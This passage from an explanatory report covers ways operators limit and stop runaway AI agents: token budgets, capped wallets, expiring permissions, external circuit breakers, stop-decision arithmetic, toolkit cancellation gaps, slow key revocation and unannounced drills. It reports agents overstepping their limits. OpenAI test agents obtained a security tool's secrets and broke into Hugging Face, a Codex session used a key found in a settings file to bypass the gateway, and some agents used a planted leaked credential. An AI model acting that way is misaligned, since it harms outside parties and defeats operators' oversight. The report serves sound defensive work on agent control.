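| Gateway settles call 5 | 170 | 0 | 30 | 700 | 100 |
| Two recovery calls also fail | 238 | 0 | 30 | 700 | 32 |

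The gateway blocks the sixth call because it could use 46,000 tokens and the subtask has only 30,000 left. The recovery pool has enough tokens for two more calls of that size. The loop therefore ends after 238,000 tokens and can't use the 700,000 meant for other subtasks.

The budget has to cover reservations as well as actual use. A healthy subtask that needed five of these calls would use 170,000 tokens but need a budget of 182,000 to get its last call approved. Chen and colleagues set budgets near the top of the range that healthy runs needed.

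A cautious reservation can tie up a lot of money. Khan's default method set aside four to six times the actual cost of calls. Even a cautious reservation can be too small, because some providers bill for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover. *Agent libOS* (2026) adds two useful rules for its own ledger. The maximum is charged if the outcome of a call is unclear, and each helper's use is charged to every agent above that helper in the chain.

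### What the experiments measured

Chen and colleagues tested their system on 127 customer-service tasks with two inexpensive models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and compared it with an agent that followed the same plan without budgets. When there was no attack, budgets did no visible harm. The success rate stayed at 76% with Qwen and rose from 83% to 86% with DeepSeek, while token use changed by less than 2%.

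The next table gives Qwen's results under the most intense version of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens without budgets | Tokens with budgets | Success without budgets | Success with budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading text after up to four tool calls | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |
| One tool result padded with 512 KiB of text | 912,800 | About 211,000 | Not stated | 3 points lower |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |

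Budgets saved only 5% of the tokens in the timeout attack, the attack that most resembles an ordinary runaway. This is probably because neither agent ran away. The attack produced at most four errors per task, and both agents had the same limits on steps and time. The experiment therefore can't show how much a ledger would save on a loop that would otherwise run all weekend.

When software stops an agent, many of the interrupted tasks could still succeed if the agent got a second chance with a small budget. When the researchers switched off this recovery, the success rate across the three attacks fell from 55–64% to 21–31%.

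The ledger counts only model tokens, so it would have missed the servers that the DN42 agent rented. It also relies on the gateway holding all the keys, so the Codex session that found an access key in a settings file would have bypassed the gateway.

### Wallets that refill themselves

Prepaid credit is a hard cap on an agent's spending only if the balance doesn't refill automatically, because the agent then can't buy anything once the credit runs out. With automatic refills, prepaid credit limits only how much the agent can spend between refills.

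Suppose the Friday agent had been drawing on a $1,000 wallet at $40 an hour. Without refills, it would have run out of credit after 25 hours, late on Saturday. With automatic $1,000 refills, the wallet would have refilled twice and the loop would have lasted the full 60 hours. An agent spending $50,000 an hour would trigger a $1,000 refill every 72 seconds.

Lichtenberg reports that the chief executive who lost up to $1,000 in a weekend had no spending limit, although many employees at the same company hit limits and have to ask for approval to spend more.

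Allowing one refill a day would limit the rate of spending to an average of about $42 an hour. A monthly maximum would restore a cap on the total. Each refill is also a good time to send an alert, because the payment system records it immediately.

### Permissions that run out

A permission can be set to end unless somebody renews it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a design in which an agent can hold an extra permission to read data for up to 60 minutes and one to write data for up to 20. The system that issued the permission withdraws it, so the agent doesn't have to cooperate. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that a helper agent's permission can't outlast its parent agent's, and that long jobs should get repeated, logged renewals instead of one long permission.

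Renewal has the same weakness as the wallet. If a program renews the permission every 20 minutes without checking anything, a looping agent can keep it indefinitely. Tying renewal to measured progress would fix this. The Friday agent had merged no records since it got stuck, so it would have lost access to the database within 20 minutes.

Few agent systems seem to have anything like an automatic stop. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, found many ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to withdraw them during use or let them expire.

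### Circuit breakers outside the agent's reach

An agent that can read a breaker's settings or passwords may be able to switch it off, and OpenAI's agents did obtain some of the security tool's secrets. A breaker therefore needs its own credentials, kept on a system the agent can't reach. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that its Sentry design, which watches agents from outside the machine they run on, can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary.

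A breaker can stop an agent quickly when its trigger is unambiguous. In *Optional Traps* (2026), researchers gave attacking agents access to a fake credential and revoked the access of any agent that used it. Three agents used the credential 39 to 59 seconds after receiving it, and the gateway then denied their next 58 requests. The other agents kept working because each agent had its own identity.

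Even this trap stopped a legitimate agent in another trial. The agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the "leaked" one, and the gateway cut it off.

A breaker that has crashed can't stop an agent, and it sends no alerts, just like a working breaker that has found no problem. With expiring permissions, by contrast, an agent loses access if the program that renews them goes down. An operator can use both, so that a runaway agent continues only if the breaker fails while the agent's permissions are still being renewed.

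### When stopping at once pays

Let p be the chance that an alert is real, r the loss per hour, D the number of hours until a person would act, and C the cost of stopping a healthy agent. Waiting costs p × r × D on average, and stopping at once costs (1 − p) × C. Software should therefore stop the agent if

p × r × D > (1 − p) × C.

The last column below gives the highest cost of a false stop at which stopping still pays.

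| Situation | p | r | D | Highest C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent like DN42's, overnight | 5% | $272 | 8 hours | About $115 |
| The same agent, with an engineer at hand | 5% | $272 | 10 minutes | About $2.40 |
| The same agent overnight, with a poor monitor | 1.2% | $272 | 8 hours | About $26 |
| Friday loop, from first alert to Monday | 5% | $40 | 52 hours | About $110 |
| Agent like the accounting agent, overnight | 5% | $50,000 | 8 hours | About $21,000 |

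The cheap Friday loop and the much faster DN42 agent have almost the same threshold for an automatic stop, because nobody would have dealt with the loop until Monday. It makes sense to give software more authority to stop agents at night and on weekends than during working hours.

Pausing an agent usually costs less than killing it, because a healthy agent can continue later. But a false pause lasts until somebody notices, so if an idle agent costs w dollars an hour in delayed work, C grows with D too. Over a long absence, pausing is worthwhile if p × r exceeds (1 − p) × w. At p = 5% and r = $272 an hour, this is true when the delayed work is worth less than about $14 an hour.

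The rule is based on a constant rate of spending. If a fan-out starts at $10 an hour and its spending rate doubles every hour, it loses about $3,700 in eight hours, while r × D gives only $80. A hard cap can make the loss smaller than r × D. With $500 left under the cap, the agent can lose at most $500, and at p = 5% stopping it is worthwhile only if a false stop costs less than $26.

The hourly loss r doesn't include harm to other people. OpenAI had planned for its test agents to use a great deal of computing, so its unplanned loss per hour was close to zero while they were breaking into Hugging Face. A rule based only on dollars would not have stopped them. An operator could add an estimate of that harm to r × D, but it would be a guess. For actions such as using a stolen password or attacking an outside system, a fixed rule to stop at once is safer than a calculation.

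Half-finished work can make C much larger than it looks. An agent that stops while moving customer records may leave some in both databases and others in neither. Restarting the agent can do damage too. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) paused and resumed agents built with LangGraph, and the agents repeated steps they had run before the pause. If one of those steps had sent a payment, the customer would have received it twice.

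### OpenAI's rules after July 2026

OpenAI's new rules leave the decision to people but limit how long they can take. The company aims to notify them within 30 minutes, then gives them 30 minutes to show that the alert is false before it expects them to pause the activity. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff paged about the most serious alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, can also end the experiment. The company is building a system to end tests automatically if nobody answers within "a short period of time", which it doesn't define.

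Even if everyone meets these targets, an agent could run for an hour between the flag and the pause.

In June, staff saw no need to stop the agents. Under the pause rule, they would need a reason to let them continue. That is sensible for tests, because OpenAI can run them again and a false pause does little harm.

Much still depends on what staff count as a false alert. Someone who traces an alert to a security test, as the staff did then, might still call it false. OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, which should leave less room for that judgement. The list won't help if the system grades an alert too low to page anyone, as seems to have happened at Hugging Face.

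### After the stop order

Pressing "cancel" doesn't always stop the action in progress. Khan tested six popular agent toolkits with small scripted programs. In all six, at least one kind of action could finish after the toolkit had reported the run as cancelled. Three toolkits reported a timeout, but the action still went through afterward. A fourth, CrewAI, reported the timeout only after the action had finished.

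Pausing an agent may not stop all its actions either. In all five toolkits that can wait for a person's approval, another action in the same step could go ahead during the wait. The tests didn't measure how often this happens, and usually only actions already under way get through. One extra action matters little if a looping agent is just running another query, but it matters a lot if the action deletes a database.

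Khan's remedy is a separate gate that every action must pass before it takes effect. It blocked all the failures in the tests and added about a millisecond to each write, but it can't block an action that reaches the outside world by another route.

Work the agent has already handed to other systems can continue for much longer. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an operator who receives a cancellation receipt, revokes the agent's key and sees its program exit. None of this affects a job the agent had already placed in another company's queue.

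| What the operator sees | What it establishes | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| A cancellation receipt | A service accepted the request to cancel | The work itself, helpers and queued messages |
| The program has exited | One program ended | Remote jobs, timers and other credentials |
| The key is revoked | Its issuer no longer accepts that key | Keys derived from it, and jobs already accepted |

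Zhu and Wang propose that each outside service refuse anything that depends on a withdrawn permission and confirm the refusal. In their small scripted tests, this block stopped a scheduled action in all four runs that used it, while the action went through in all three runs without it. If a service can't confirm, their system reports the outcome as unknown. Operators should also treat the outcome as unknown, because a missing reply can easily be mistaken for a successful stop.

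API keys can also keep working for minutes after they are deleted. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) describes a test in which a researcher at the security company Aikido created ten Google keys, deleted them, and kept sending three to five requests a second with each. The time from deletion to the last successful request ranged from nearly 8 minutes to nearly 23, with a median of about 16. In 23 minutes, an agent spending $272 an hour would spend about $104, and one spending $50,000 an hour would spend about $19,000.

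Access also faded unevenly. One minute after the key was deleted, 79% of requests still succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. A looping agent that retries every failed call could therefore keep running even when the key fails most of the time.

How long a deleted key keeps working depends on its type. Google's newer Gemini keys stopped working in about a minute, and its service account keys in about five seconds. Google first declined to fix the slow keys, then reopened Leon's report as a top-priority bug on 22 May 2026. Leon advises allowing 30 minutes for a deletion to take effect. During that time, an operator should also stop the agent's program and shut down any machines it has rented.

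### Testing with a planted runaway

An operator can measure all these delays by releasing a harmless runaway, such as an agent that repeats a read-only query from a test account with a hard spending cap of $50. One person outside the on-call team should know about the test and be able to end it. The test should start at a random hour, because about three quarters of the week falls outside a 40-hour working week.

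Before the alarm goes off, the planted agent should start one helper, put one job in a queue and schedule another for an hour later, because a careless stop would miss these. A separate program can keep sending a request every second with the agent's key, as Leon did, and record the last one that succeeds. The test account's alert thresholds need lowering in proportion to its spending, or a $5 loop will never trigger them.

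Here is how one invented drill might go:

| Time on Saturday | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:10 | The agent starts to loop |
| 03:25 | A rule pages the engineer on duty |
| 03:50 | The engineer recognises a loop |
| 03:55 | The engineer deletes the key and cancels the run |
| 04:11 | The last request succeeds |

The alarm delay was 15 minutes, the detection latency was 40 minutes and the time to stop was 21 minutes. Sixteen of those 21 minutes passed after the engineer gave the order, so a key that stopped working sooner would have helped more than a faster engineer.

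A few successful drills don't prove much. If five drills out of five end within an hour, the true success rate could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. Twenty out of twenty would raise that lower limit to 86%. Automated tests can run far more often than drills. OpenAI is adding programs that regularly check whether its controls work, and decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. These test the software, while an unannounced drill also shows whether anyone answers the page and feels entitled to stop the agent.

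Drills can teach staff to assume that the next alert is only a drill. To prevent this, the operator can require staff to stop the agent before they find out whether the alert is real. The operator should also test whether the software stops a healthy but unusual job, such as a large weekly batch. If it does, the time and work needed to get the job running again give a realistic value for C.
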